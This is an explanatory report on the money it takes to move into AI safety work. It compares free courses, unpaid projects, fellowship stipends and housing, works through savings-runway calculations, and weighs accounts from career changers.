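# Financial barriers to entering AI safety research

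## What paid and unpaid routes lead into AI safety?

AI safety is the research, policy and supporting work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, study their inner workings and look for ways to keep them under control. Policy staff draft rules and advise governments, and fieldbuilders run the courses, fellowships and grant programmes that bring in new people. They work for frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), universities, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as METR, which assesses whether new models could cause a catastrophe. The field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers-advice nonprofit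 80,000 Hours.

Few newcomers go straight into an AI safety job. They commonly spend months first on study, volunteer projects and fixed-term placements, and are paid for only part of that time. Savings or family help can cover their living expenses for the rest. This raises the question of whether a richer person has a better chance of entering the field than an equally able poorer one. Programmes publish what they pay, so pay is well documented. Few entrants have written about their own finances, and those who have chose to do so, so they may not be typical. Very little is known about entrants' family backgrounds.

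### From a first course to a first job

The usual first step is free. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour online course taken over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two to three hours before each two-hour video discussion with about eight others. BlueDot Impact doesn't charge for any of its cohort courses; it describes itself as a philanthropic startup and has raised $71 million. The six-week version takes five hours a week, so newcomers can do it in the evenings around a job without losing pay.

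Most people who take such a course do not end up working in the field. BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, with "100s" now working on making AI go well. 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure of nearly 1,000 full-time AI safety workers out of 7,000 people reached. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with its own estimate of the field's total size.

Upskilling, which comes next or alongside, is study and practice, usually outside a degree, to qualify for AI safety work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says a technical newcomer needs programming, some university mathematics and a working knowledge of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. Free lectures and online textbooks cover most of this, so learning it mainly takes time. The guide also reports a rough hiring test from Google DeepMind, which would probably interview a would-be research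 engineer who can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in "a few hundred hours". If that means 300 hours, the work takes 30 weeks at ten hours a week, or under eight weeks at forty. The faster schedule requires living for about two months without a wage, so people who need one take the slower schedule.

The length of this stage varies widely. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns that others may need several years and that many find it hard to learn alone without structure or a mentor. Bootcamps provide both structure and mentors. According to *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants*, ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches machine-learning engineering in person in London for four to five weeks. Fees are unusual at this stage, but the University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety*, an eight-week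 summer bootcamp in 2026, cost £3,000, with scholarships available. Warwick aimed it at working researchers as much as at beginners.

Newcomers then need work to show, and they tend to produce it in their spare time. The smallest option is BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, which involves 25 hours of work, a weekly check-in with an expert and a published write-up. It is free, and participants can apply for a grant to buy computing power. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, takes much more time. Its spring 2026 round, announced in *SPAR Spring 2026*, had more than 130 remote, part-time projects lasting three months, each under a mentor. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for the programme, describes it as volunteer research taking 5 to 20 hours a week, which comes to 65 to 260 hours over thirteen weeks. As of April 2025, SPAR paid neither mentors nor mentees, although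 it bought computing power for some projects.

AI Safety Camp, another three-month online programme, has tried to pay its participants stipends but mostly lacked the money. A stipend is a payment for living costs given to a fellow or student, often without the benefits or protections of employment. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, a 2025 appeal to donors, proposed $1,500 for each project lead and $1,000 for each team member for the whole three months, to free young researchers from side jobs. Project leads would be paid first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. The camp needed $40,000 in donations to run 25 projects, or $300,000 to run 40 projects with stipends.

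Donors could fund AI Safety Camp without funding stipends. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, which recruited leads for the January to April 2026 camp, said that the organisers had no stipend money and that any stipend funding that arrived later would go only to participants living in low-income countries. Leads still had to work at least ten hours a week. For the next camp, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* budgets for organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, but lists no payment to participants.

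The first route with regular pay is the fellowship, a fixed-term training and research placement with a mentor that usually lasts a few months. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, describes fellowships as the default way for researchers to enter the field and expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to complete a technical one in 2026. MATS, among the best known, runs for twelve weeks in Berkeley and London; *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* lists a monthly stipend plus housing, meals and travel. Pivotal pays fellows for nine weeks in London, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, and ERA pays them for ten weeks in Cambridge, according to *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*. On the policy side, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* runs for three months in London. Anyone with a job has to resign or negotiate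 leave to take one of these placements.

Philanthropy pays for much of this. Zurek thinks the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of philanthropic money in AI safety.

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek's own count, which was unpublished when she wrote. Pay begins only after selection, and much of the work that helps people get selected is unpaid. BlueDot Impact designs its free course to make people strong candidates for fellowships, and ARENA points to former students who went on to MATS and Pivotal. These unpaid steps are not compulsory. MATS says that it looks for people whom traditional pipelines overlook, and it welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience. But its announcement does not give the share of fellows who arrive that way, so it is hard to tell how much the unpaid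 work matters.

There are also far fewer paid fellowships for people who do not do research. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, of about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows in 2026. Zurek thinks personal connections are the most promising way for generalists, such as operations managers, to get a first job.

Some fellowships offer funded extensions. MATS offers 6 to 12 further months, and more than 80% of those who apply get them. Pivotal funds strong projects for up to six months, and ERA gives its top fellows funded positions of six months or more. People without a fellowship can apply for a grant. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* go up to $20,000 and can cover living costs, while its *Career Transition Grants* support longer full-time moves into the field. These larger grants do not make recipients employees, and BlueDot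 wants to see concrete recent work before awarding one, so applicants have usually already found time for that work.

The next step is a job with an ordinary salary, though not everyone gets one. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Zurek cautions that MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows better than most programmes do. She also says that experienced researchers who could supervise juniors are scarce, so organisations hire the few juniors who need little supervision.

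Side by side, the usual terms look like this:

| Step or route | Usual length | What the newcomer gets or pays | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | About 30 hours, over 1 to 6 weeks | Free, unpaid | Philanthropy |
| Self-study | Months to several years | Unpaid; materials mostly free | The newcomer |
| Bootcamp | 4 to 8 weeks | Unpaid; occasionally a fee | The programme or the participant |
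| Part-time project | 25 hours to 3 months | Usually unpaid; sometimes computing costs | Philanthropy, for organisers and tools |
| Fellowship | 8 to 12 weeks | Stipend, often with travel or housing | Mostly philanthropy |
| Extension or grant | Up to about a year | Stipend or lump sum | Mostly philanthropy |
| Job | Open-ended | Salary | Employer |
| Funded doctorate | 4 to 6 years | Stipend throughout | University |
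| Direct move from a technology job | No break | Salary throughout | Employers |

### The doctorate and the direct move

A doctorate is a slower paid route that takes four to six years. 80,000 Hours notes that the vast majority of people who lead research have one. A funded student can count on an income for the whole period. Boston University, for instance, pays service stipends weekly, at a rate based on a 52-week year, in return for work such as teaching and research. A student who picks a suitable topic and supervisor can do AI safety research from the first year and avoid the gaps between three-month placements.

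80,000 Hours expects successful applicants to leading machine-learning programmes to have a couple of publications and good references, and says that getting these may well take a year or two as a research assistant. Research assistant posts are also competitive. BlueDot's transition grants generally do not cover a master's degree or a doctorate, so this route depends on university funding at almost every stage.

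A strong software engineer can skip nearly all of this. 80,000 Hours says such engineers can apply right now for roles running experiments on AI models, even without a background in machine learning. One hiring manager at Anthropic said they would immediately interview anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library in a few weeks. Engineers who need more practice first can get it while earning a salary in an ordinary engineering job, which the guide considers the best training. But this route requires already having a good technology job or being able to get one. Demand has also been moving towards experienced people, according to Zurek, who draws on interviews that John Teichman of MATS held with hiring managers. This shift helps engineers with a decade of experience more than recent graduates.

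### Opportunity cost, liquidity and risk

"I can't afford it" covers at least three different problems, and more money does not solve them equally well.

An engineer earning $15,000 a month would give up $8,600 a month to join MATS, where the monthly stipend is $6,400. Free housing and meals would offset some of that loss, but she might also miss a promotion. This is an opportunity cost, meaning the pay and advancement a person gives up by leaving or declining another job. If she has savings and could easily live on the stipend, her decision depends on how much she wants the work, though a higher stipend would make it easier.

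A recent graduate with student debts has no large salary to give up. His problem is runway, the number of months his savings can cover the gap between his spending and his income. With $3,000 in the bank, no income, and $2,000 a month in rent, food and loan repayments, he can last about six and a half weeks. The 300 hours of practice described above would take seven and a half weeks full-time, so he would run out of money about a week before finishing, even if the practice would have led to a job that repaid the cost many times over. Economists call this a liquidity constraint. A loan would solve his problem, though not the engineer's, but few lenders would back a plan whose next stage is an application with a 3% chance of success.

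Suppose a parent with a steady job and six months of savings gets the same MATS offer. She can cover her expenses for the twelve weeks, and the stipend may match her current wage. She turns it down because the fellowship ends in April and nobody has promised her a job after that. Three in four earlier fellows found work in the field, and many of the rest may have good jobs elsewhere, but she can't know whether she will do as well, and a bad year would also hurt her children. A sensible person who is averse to this kind of risk can refuse a move that would leave her better off on average. A two-year contract at her present wage would probably persuade her more than a larger stipend for three months.

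Family money also affects each person differently. A gift of $20,000 would barely affect the engineer's choice. It would cover the graduate's living expenses for ten more months, enough time to finish his practice and apply for several rounds of fellowships. The parent might never spend it, but having it as insurance could allow her to accept an offer.

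## What does it cost to train and search for work without pay?

A person who leaves a job to study AI safety still has to pay for housing and food. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) houses people working on AI safety and similar causes in an old hotel in Blackpool, a seaside town in northern England. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.) Guests who can fund themselves pay from £30 a night for a room and vegan food, or about £900 a month. *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025) says that the centre supports residents at half the cost of major cities, which suggests about £1,800 a month for the same basics in London. That comparison comes from an appeal to donors, so it is only a rough guide. Neither figure includes phone bills, clothes or debt repayments.

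Lost pay can be a much bigger cost. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (October 2026) reported that Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a nearly $200,000-a-year software job at Amazon for a Pivotal fellowship at a third of the pay. Someone who refused the same job to study at home would give up almost $17,000 a month before tax and get no stipend.

People who resign also lose the benefits their employers paid for. Many Americans get health insurance through their jobs and have to buy their own or join a partner's plan after they leave, while Britain's National Health Service treats residents whether or not they work. Employers' pension contributions stop in both countries, and early contributions are worth the most because they have the longest to grow. If a 30-year-old misses £1,000 of contributions that would have grown by 4% a year after inflation, her pension pot will be nearly £4,000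 smaller at 65.

Technical learners may need to rent computing power too. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative gives fellows on its nine-week summer programme up to $10,000 in computing credits, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. That maximum equals their stipend. Beginners who repeat small experiments should need far less, but they have to buy computing power themselves or find a grant.

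Unpaid months also leave a gap on the CV. Some AI safety employers care more about what an applicant did during those months than about the gap itself. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, advised applicants in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) to do the kind of research they wanted to be hired for and to publish the code. A bank or an insurance company may see eight months without a job and a project it cannot judge. The gap therefore does the most harm when the move into AI safety fails and the person has to go back to an ordinary employer.

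### How savings buy attempts

A short formula gives the time a person has:

**runway in months = savings ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)**

When income doesn't cover spending, where a person lives matters as much as what she has saved. With £3,600 in savings and no income, a learner who spends £1,800 a month in London runs out of money after two months, while one who spends £900 a month in Blackpool runs out after four.

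If each learner's parents send £1,800, the gift covers one more month in London and two more in Blackpool. Part-time work can add more months than the gift. If the London learner earns £900 a month at weekends, her original £3,600 lasts four months instead of two, though she has less time to study.

Extra months matter because most applications fail. Suppose that a round of applications takes a month and that each round has a probability of 0.1 of producing an offer. The chance of at least one offer in *n* rounds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which gives these results:

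| Learner | Savings | Runway | Rounds | Chance of an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | £3,600 | 2 months | 2 | 19% |
| London, with gift | £5,400 | 3 months | 3 | 27% |
| Blackpool | £3,600 | 4 months | 4 | 34% |
| Blackpool, with gift | £5,400 | 6 months | 6 | 47% |

All four learners are equally able, but the last is more than twice as likely as the first to get an offer. This is an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's real chances.

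Many real programmes are harder to get into. A three-month research fellowship in Cape Town accepted about one applicant in 100, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The foundation's fellowship for doctoral students took 14 people from 240 applications, or about 6%, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. An applicant with a 3% chance per round has a 6% chance of an offer over two rounds and a 17% chance over six. Having enough savings for six rounds instead of two still nearly triples the chance of an offer, but five in six people would spend six months' money and not get one. Applicants can improve these odds by applying to several programmes in the same month, if they have time to complete the applications.

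Results from real rounds are also correlated, because an applicant whom one programme rejects for weak programming will probably be rejected by the next for the same reason. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance each time and the other half have none. The average chance is still 10%, but only 37% of applicants would have an offer after six rounds, compared with 47% if everyone had a 10% chance each time. Hobbhahn thought that the organisations that turned him down had chosen correctly, because the person who got the job was clearly a better fit. If he is right about most rejections, applicants would use their savings better by taking some of those months to improve than by sending the same application six times.

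A hiring round can take far longer than a month. One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews and a work trial. Living in London for that long without an income would cost £14,400. A candidate who already has a job can stay on full pay while they wait.

### Three accounts from 2026

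That professional was one of 18 in a set of interviews published in 2026, which also included seven leaders and recruiters from AI safety organisations. The professionals had an average of 15 years of experience, in work ranging from law to healthcare. Thirteen people described entering AI safety as their most complicated career move. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring programmes, often on top of full-time work.

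Three people said they could afford the move into AI safety but knew others who could not. Another three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. Seven no longer felt that carrying on was sustainable, though money was not always the reason. Some could not tell whether anyone in the field wanted them. One person with ten years in product management was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what sort of project would count.

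The sample is small and probably skewed. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' first article, so they were already following the field closely. People who ran out of money early and went back to their old jobs had less reason to answer. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found work from those still looking. Their figures cannot be used to estimate what share of career changers are stopped by a lack of money, but they show that some experienced people who had earned good salaries find the search hard to sustain.

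A freelance web designer gave a more detailed account in June 2026. The designer had decided to move into AI safety in late 2025, partly out of worry about how AI was changing web design. Two careers advisers encouraged the plan and recommended volunteering. The designer did user research and redesigned a page for one organisation, then rebuilt another's whole website and set up a database for it. Commercial work provided income in the meantime, though the designer treated it "like a side project" for six months. By June the designer had some promising leads but no contract.

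Both organisations got skilled work without paying for it. The designer got experience and contacts, which may still lead to a job. The designer did not object to volunteering itself, but worried about what happens when people care a great deal about a cause, need to work free to get noticed, and hear that they ought to make sacrifices for it. The designer had heard "whispers of exploitation" but described no specific case, so the account is weak evidence of how common exploitation is, though better evidence of what volunteering requires. Freelancers can take less paid work for a while and live on what they still earn, whereas a nurse on fixed shifts would have to volunteer on her days off.

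The clearest argument about money is in the third account, an essay by an editor who spent fifteen years in Russian-language media before moving to the United States. The editor says that someone who can study, write and volunteer for six months without much income is receiving a subsidy, which may come from savings, family, a partner's wages or having few obligations. "That's not bad, but it isn't neutral," the editor writes. At the London prices above, the subsidy would be worth £10,800.

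The editor also thinks that the barriers reinforce one another. A mid-career person from abroad may have to explain an unfamiliar degree, write in a second language and get to know people in a distant city while supporting a household. Good public work can partly make up for the degree, but it brings in no income and takes evenings that the person might otherwise spend earning money or sleeping. A programme that removes only one obstacle can therefore leave the person no closer to entering the field.

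This is one person's experience, as the editor acknowledges. Still, somebody has to pay for six months of food and rent, so the point about the subsidy does not depend on a large sample. One account can't show how many capable people this keeps out. The subsidy is also not always a sign of privilege, since an engineer who saved for ten years paid for her own.

Giving up a salary shows that a person cares about AI safety, but it is a poor test of commitment because the sacrifice is so unequal. A committed parent with no savings can't spend two months without pay, while a person with a rich family can spend a year on a passing interest. This weakens the argument, made by some people in the field, that a certain amount of difficulty is useful because it selects for commitment.

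### Should careers advisers warn people?

Heramb Podar wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, online by September 2024, that the movement did "a terrible job" of explaining how hard it can be to find work in AI safety. Podar wanted advisers to talk openly about how few people get funding, and organisations to publish figures such as "10 out of 300" in their application forms. Podar also wanted newcomers to have someone slightly more experienced to talk to about rejections and how long their money would last.

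One reply was more optimistic. Its writer expected hiring to improve quickly and thought most people faced little risk, because other employers want people who understand machine learning, so technical study is probably not wasted even if it doesn't lead to an AI safety job. The writer added in a footnote that this applied mainly to machine learning and less, if at all, to people preparing for policy, strategy or fieldbuilding. The writer still thought advisers should be slower to recommend AI safety to anyone at risk of hardship, since careers guides seem to suit readers who can spend months unemployed.

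The reply is right that the loss is smaller for a programmer than for someone who has spent six months reading about AI treaties. But skills that will be valuable later don't help a person who has £200 left and needs money this month. She may have to take the first job she can get, which may not use machine learning. Technical skills may also lose their value. The web designer was a developer too, and had begun to doubt the future of that work.

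The forecast about hiring has been half right, in that the funding has arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution, a new research organisation, had raised $160 million and had nearly 30 staff by August 2026. In September, *Open Thread 451* reported that Coefficient Giving was offering up to $20 million each to found new safety organisations, with more in exceptional cases. A new mathematics institute wanted to hire 10 to 30 people by January.

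Much of it goes to people with a track record, though. Resolution wanted an operations chief who had, for instance, led a startup through several funding rounds or run operations at a frontier lab. In the 2026 interviews, one organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and others left jobs open for months rather than risk hiring the wrong person. Someone else in the forum thread had predicted that organisations would grow slowly and painfully, whatever their funding, and that prediction has held up better for newcomers.

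In November, 80,000 Hours (2026) published a piece subtitled "Spend 2027 working on AI safety". Encouraging people is fine, but a reader with three months' savings also needs to know the odds of getting a job and the usual wait. Writers could advise her to keep her job until she has an offer, or to set a date and a bank balance at which she will stop, without telling her to give up now.

### Studying and volunteering part-time

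The safest way to cut the cost is to stay employed. The free courses and remote projects described earlier let people learn while keeping their wages, pension and insurance. They also avoid a gap in their work history if the attempt to enter the field fails.

People who train for AI safety research while keeping a full-time job give up their free time. SPAR's most demanding projects take 20 hours a week, which makes a 60-hour week for someone with a 40-hour job. The editor found that this kind of parallel work takes time away from rest, health and relationships. One of the professionals interviewed spent nights and weekends building tools for testing AI models, without pay.

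People with no free time can't take part-time remote courses. A single parent may have no childcare in the evening, and a warehouse worker whose shifts change every week can't promise to attend the same video call every Thursday. People with two jobs are already working during those hours. Carers with only five hours a week can still take a slow course, but 300 hours of practice would take them more than a year. Remote learners also miss the casual conversations through which people hear about openings, and going to conferences to make up for that costs money.

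### Paid trial tasks

The editor would like organisations to pay newcomers for small tasks, such as translating a safety guide or testing a model. Donors may object that their money is limited and the applicants are unproven. The editor replies that a paid task produces useful work and shows what the person can do, whereas months of volunteering put the whole risk on the newcomer.

If an organisation paid £25 an hour for eight hours of tests, each candidate would get £200. Paying all 670 applicants for one job would cost £134,000, which is more than an organisation could reasonably spend. But paying a shortlist of 20 would cost £4,000, which is small compared with a year's salary. It seems reasonable to expect organisations to pay shortlisted candidates, especially when the tests take a full day or more.

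The £200 would cover the London learner's living costs for a little over three days. Paid tests therefore pay applicants fairly for their work but add little runway unless they lead to regular contracts. They don't help applicants rejected at CV screening, which one interviewee said took 30 seconds per CV. Three organisations in the interviews admitted that they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, so experienced newcomers may often be rejected at this stage. Some candidates also hold visas or employment contracts that forbid other paid work. People who live far away may have to turn down tests held in person over several days.

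### Free and subsidised housing

CEEALAR aims to cover room and board, the largest item in most budgets. It began as the EA Hotel in 2018, when Greg Colbourn, a successful cryptocurrency investor, bought a 17-bedroom hotel for £130,000. Slate Star Codex's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2018) reported that he planned to house and feed researchers for free for up to two years, and thought this might cost as little as £5,700 a year per person, or £475 a month. In a later appeal, CEEALAR put the cost at £625 a month.

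Residents whom CEEALAR selects for their work now pay between nothing and £900 a month, depending on their means. Some who need it also receive a stipend for other expenses. A first stay lasts up to six weeks, and residents can apply to extend it to a year. Applicants don't need credentials. A free place would eliminate nearly all of the London learner's spending, so her £3,600 in savings would last many times longer.

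One person used a stay at CEEALAR to move from data science into AI safety research, and two other residents, from banking and technology, won a grant to start a bootcamp. CEEALAR picked these examples for a fundraising appeal, and some of the people might have managed without CEEALAR's help.

CEEALAR's own finances go up and down. It had four months' money left in November 2023 and about eighteen months' worth the following year. By November 2025, it told donors, it was back to four months, lacked around 90% of its 2026 budget, and had a nineteenth-century roof at risk of collapse. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* also warned that the hotel would run out of money within months. CEEALAR was still inviting applications in April 2026, after the four months had passed, so it had evidently found some money or cut its spending. It is therefore still worth applying, but applicants thinking of giving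 up a flat can't assume the hotel will stay open for a year.

CEEALAR has room for only 15 to 20 residents at a time, in private or two-person rooms. That suits single people who can leave home. Homeowners would still have to pay their mortgages, and parents could hardly bring their children. Foreign visitors may not be able to stay the full year, because the standard visa allows six months, as CEEALAR noted in 2022. Beginners who do not yet know what they want to work on will also struggle. According to CEEALAR's *Extend your stay*, residents who want to stay longer have to show measurable progress and, in some cases, signs of outside interest such as job interviews.

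Other free housing has more conditions. In *Pause House, Blackpool*, Colbourn offered a room and food next door to CEEALAR, plus £50 a week for those who needed it. In return, he asked for at least 20 hours a week of campaigning or public education in favour of a halt to advanced AI development. People with an income were to pay £20 a day, roughly what their stay cost him. At that rate, a campaigner who also received the £50 would get £190 a week in cash and kind, or £9.50 for each of the 20 hours. Residents could study in their remaining time, but the offer didn't help people who wanted to do technical research and did not support a halt.

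Nearly 60 people lived rent-free in Berkeley throughout July 2026 at a bootcamp for online video makers, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. Each had to post a video by 11:59 pm every day, and anyone who missed a deadline had to leave the house. A participant who had sublet her own room for the month could then have nowhere to live.

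## What do fellowships pay, and what do they leave uncovered?

Fellowship pay varies widely between programmes. In London, Pivotal's standard stipend works out at about £2,900 a month, while Anthropic pays its fellows about £10,000 a month. Programmes quote pay by the week, the month or the whole placement. Multiplying a weekly amount by 52 and dividing by 12 gives a monthly figure for comparison. Dollar equivalents of sterling amounts below assume $1.35 to the pound.

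Anthropic pays the most. For cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. This is equivalent to $200,000 a year, about the same as the Amazon salary that Matthew Khoriaty turned down, but the fellowship lasts only four months. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reported the same rate in June and put the total at a little more than $65,000. Fellows in Britain get £2,310 a week. Fellows also get benefits that vary by country, but Anthropic's posting lists no housing or meals.

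MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month, or about $17,700 over the winter 2027 programme, and also covers housing, meals and travel. London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, where fellows write a technical paper in teams of three or four, pays £15,000 for 13 weeks. It also covers food and flights, but fellows must pay rent from their stipend.

Two other British programmes pay £1,000 a week. ERA offers £10,000 for ten weeks in Cambridge, and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers £12,000 for twelve weeks in London. GovAI pays more in the United States, where its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers $21,000 for twelve weeks. Pivotal offered fellows £6,000 and senior fellows £8,000 for nine weeks in summer 2026, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. In Massachusetts, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Summer Research Fellowship,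 AI Safety (Summer 2026)* paid $10,000 for nine weeks.

ARENA, SPAR and AI Safety Camp pay no stipend, although ARENA houses and feeds its participants.

| Programme | Length | Stipend per month | Housing | Meals | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $16,700 (£10,000 in Britain) | None listed | None listed | Benefits |
| GovAI, Washington | 12 weeks | $7,600 | None listed | Weekday lunch | Travel support |
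| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £5,000 ($6,750) | None listed | Food | Flights |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 | Covered | Covered | Travel |
| ERA | 10 weeks | £4,330 ($5,850) | Unclear | In working hours | Travel |
| GovAI, London | 12 weeks | £4,330 ($5,850) | None listed | Weekday lunch | Travel support |
| Pivotal, senior fellow | 9 weeks | £3,850 ($5,200) | £2,000 for non-Londoners | Weekdays | Travel |
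| Cambridge Boston | 9 weeks | $4,800 | Free for non-locals | Weekdays | Computing credits |
| Pivotal, fellow | 9 weeks | £2,890 ($3,900) | £2,000 for non-Londoners | Weekdays | Travel |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | **No stipend** | Covered | Covered | Travel and visa costs |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | **No stipend** | Remote | Remote | Some computing costs |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, part-time | **No stipend** | Online | Online | Some project costs |

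ERA is unclear about whether it covers housing. It promises on its website to cover lodging, but mentions only visas, meals and travel in its winter 2027 announcement. Applicants comparing offers may want to ask ERA, since two and a half months' rent in Cambridge could take a large part of the £10,000.

MATS pays at a rate of $76,800 a year and provides a free room and food. Pivotal's standard stipend is equivalent to £34,700 a year. People in the field still talk about living on a "modest stipend", a description that fits Pivotal better than MATS, where it is a stretch, and is plainly wrong for Anthropic.

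The best-paying programmes also give fellows large budgets for computing power, which can't be spent on living costs such as rent. MATS allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month, two and a half times their stipend, and Anthropic allows about $15,000.

### How stipends have risen

Anthropic launched its fellowship programme in December 2024, offering a first group of 10 to 15 fellows $2,100 a week, or $9,100 a month, for six months. It said the fellows would not officially be employees. The programme was mainly for mid-career technical professionals, who tend to have larger salaries to give up. Today's fellows earn about $66,700 in four months, more than the first group earned in six.

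MATS once had no money of its own for stipends. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, paid scholars $14,400 for completing the programme. That is $5,200 a month over twelve weeks, though the figure is hard to date exactly because the page mixes details of several cohorts. For summer 2026, MATS offered $15,000 for twelve weeks, or about $5,400 a month. The monthly rate fell to $5,000 for a ten-week autumn programme, then rose to $6,400 for winter 2027. Housing and travel came with the stipend throughout.

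Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, advertised a stipend of £11,000 for 13 weeks, and Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, advertised the same sum for the programme that runs until October 2026. The next cohort will get £15,000. In 2025, Pivotal paid £5,000 for nine weeks, and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* offered £11,000. For ERA's winter 2026 programme, the listings site Opportunity Desk listed a salary equivalent to £34,125 a year, paid for eight weeks.

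| Programme | Earlier monthly rate | Latest monthly rate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9,100 (2025) | $16,700 | 83% |
| ERA | £2,840 (winter 2026) | £4,330 | 52% |
| LASR Labs | £3,670 (2024 to 2026) | £5,000 | 36% |
| MATS | $5,200 (early programme) | $6,400 | 23% |
| Pivotal, fellow | £2,410 (2025) | £2,890 | 20% |
| GovAI, London | £3,970 (summer 2025) | £4,330 | 9% |

ERA's 2027 fellows get £1,490 a month more than its 2026 fellows, who also got free accommodation. If the 2027 fellows have to rent their own rooms, rent could easily use up the increase.

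The programmes do not explain why they raised their pay, but competition is a plausible reason, since they recruit from the same pool of applicants. LASR Labs names MATS, Pivotal and ERA as good alternatives in its announcement.

### What free housing is worth

MATS pays slightly less cash than LASR Labs, but a fellow who has to move will probably be better off at MATS because it provides housing. Two other programmes give a rough idea of what that housing is worth. Pivotal's £2,000 contribution comes to £960 a month, or about $1,300. LawAI, a legal research institute, pays its winter fellows £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 if they relocate to Cambridge for ten weeks. If they spent the whole £7,000 on housing, it would come to £3,030 a month, or $4,100, but some of it presumably goes on the move.

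Adding those amounts to the MATS stipend brings the package to between $7,700 and $10,500 a month, not counting meals. After paying the same range of housing costs, an Anthropic fellow would still have between $12,600 and $15,400 a month left, at least $6,200 more than a MATS fellow.

MATS's free housing helps a fellow less if she already has a home elsewhere. Someone with a year's lease in Chicago, for example, usually keeps paying that rent while she lives in Berkeley, unless she can sublet.

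Local fellows can be worse off than those who relocate. Pivotal's £2,000 is only for people who don't already live in London, and the Cambridge Boston programme gives free housing only to non-locals. This is reasonable because locals don't have to move, but a Londoner on the standard stipend still has to pay nine weeks of London rent out of £6,000, and has no cheaper flat elsewhere to return to afterwards.

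### One fellow's year

A monthly rate is a poor guide to whether a person can cover a full year's expenses. An American might start MATS with no savings and a flat at home that she can't sublet. During the fellowship, she would spend $400 a week on rent for the flat, insurance and other bills. She would then spend $600 a week at home for four weeks while she waits for a six-month extension to begin.

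MATS pays $7,680 a month during extensions, $1,280 more than the fellowship stipend, but the announcement doesn't list free housing for this stage. In this example, the fellow therefore gives up her old flat and lives in Berkeley on $900 a week. When the extension ends, she spends ten more weeks there looking for a job.

She also has to plan for tax. MATS has warned participants that they may owe tax on their grants under the rules of their country of residence. Suppose she sets aside 20%.

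| Stage | Weeks | Income | Tax | Spending | Savings at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 12 | $17,700 | $3,500 | $4,800 | $9,400 |
| Gap | 4 | $0 | $0 | $2,400 | $7,000 |
| Extension | 26 | $46,100 | $9,200 | $23,400 | $20,500 |
| Job search | 10 | $0 | $0 | $9,000 | $11,500 |

She does fairly well, ending the year with $11,500 and nine months of research experience. All the spending figures are assumptions, but the extension clearly matters most, because it provides more than 70% of her income. Without it, she would go home in April with $9,400, enough for just under 16 weeks of spending.

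Most applicants for a MATS extension now get one. Earlier scholars had to raise money for their extensions from outside funders partway through the programme, while doing the research that those funders would judge. MATS ran workshops to help them apply.

If she doesn't get an extension, she could try for another fellowship, but the wait from application deadline to first day is about 8 weeks at Pivotal, 16 at LASR Labs, 18 at ERA and 19 at MATS. Waiting 16 weeks at home would cost her $9,600, slightly more than she saved. She can avoid some of the wait by applying during her first fellowship, but this takes time from the research that would make her a stronger candidate.

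A fellow can't fit in two placements over the winter. The 2027 programmes at MATS, LASR Labs, GovAI, ERA and LawAI all start between 11 January and 1 February and finish between 26 March and 10 April. Someone who misses one has usually missed the others. Fellows from all five will also start looking for jobs within about two weeks of one another.

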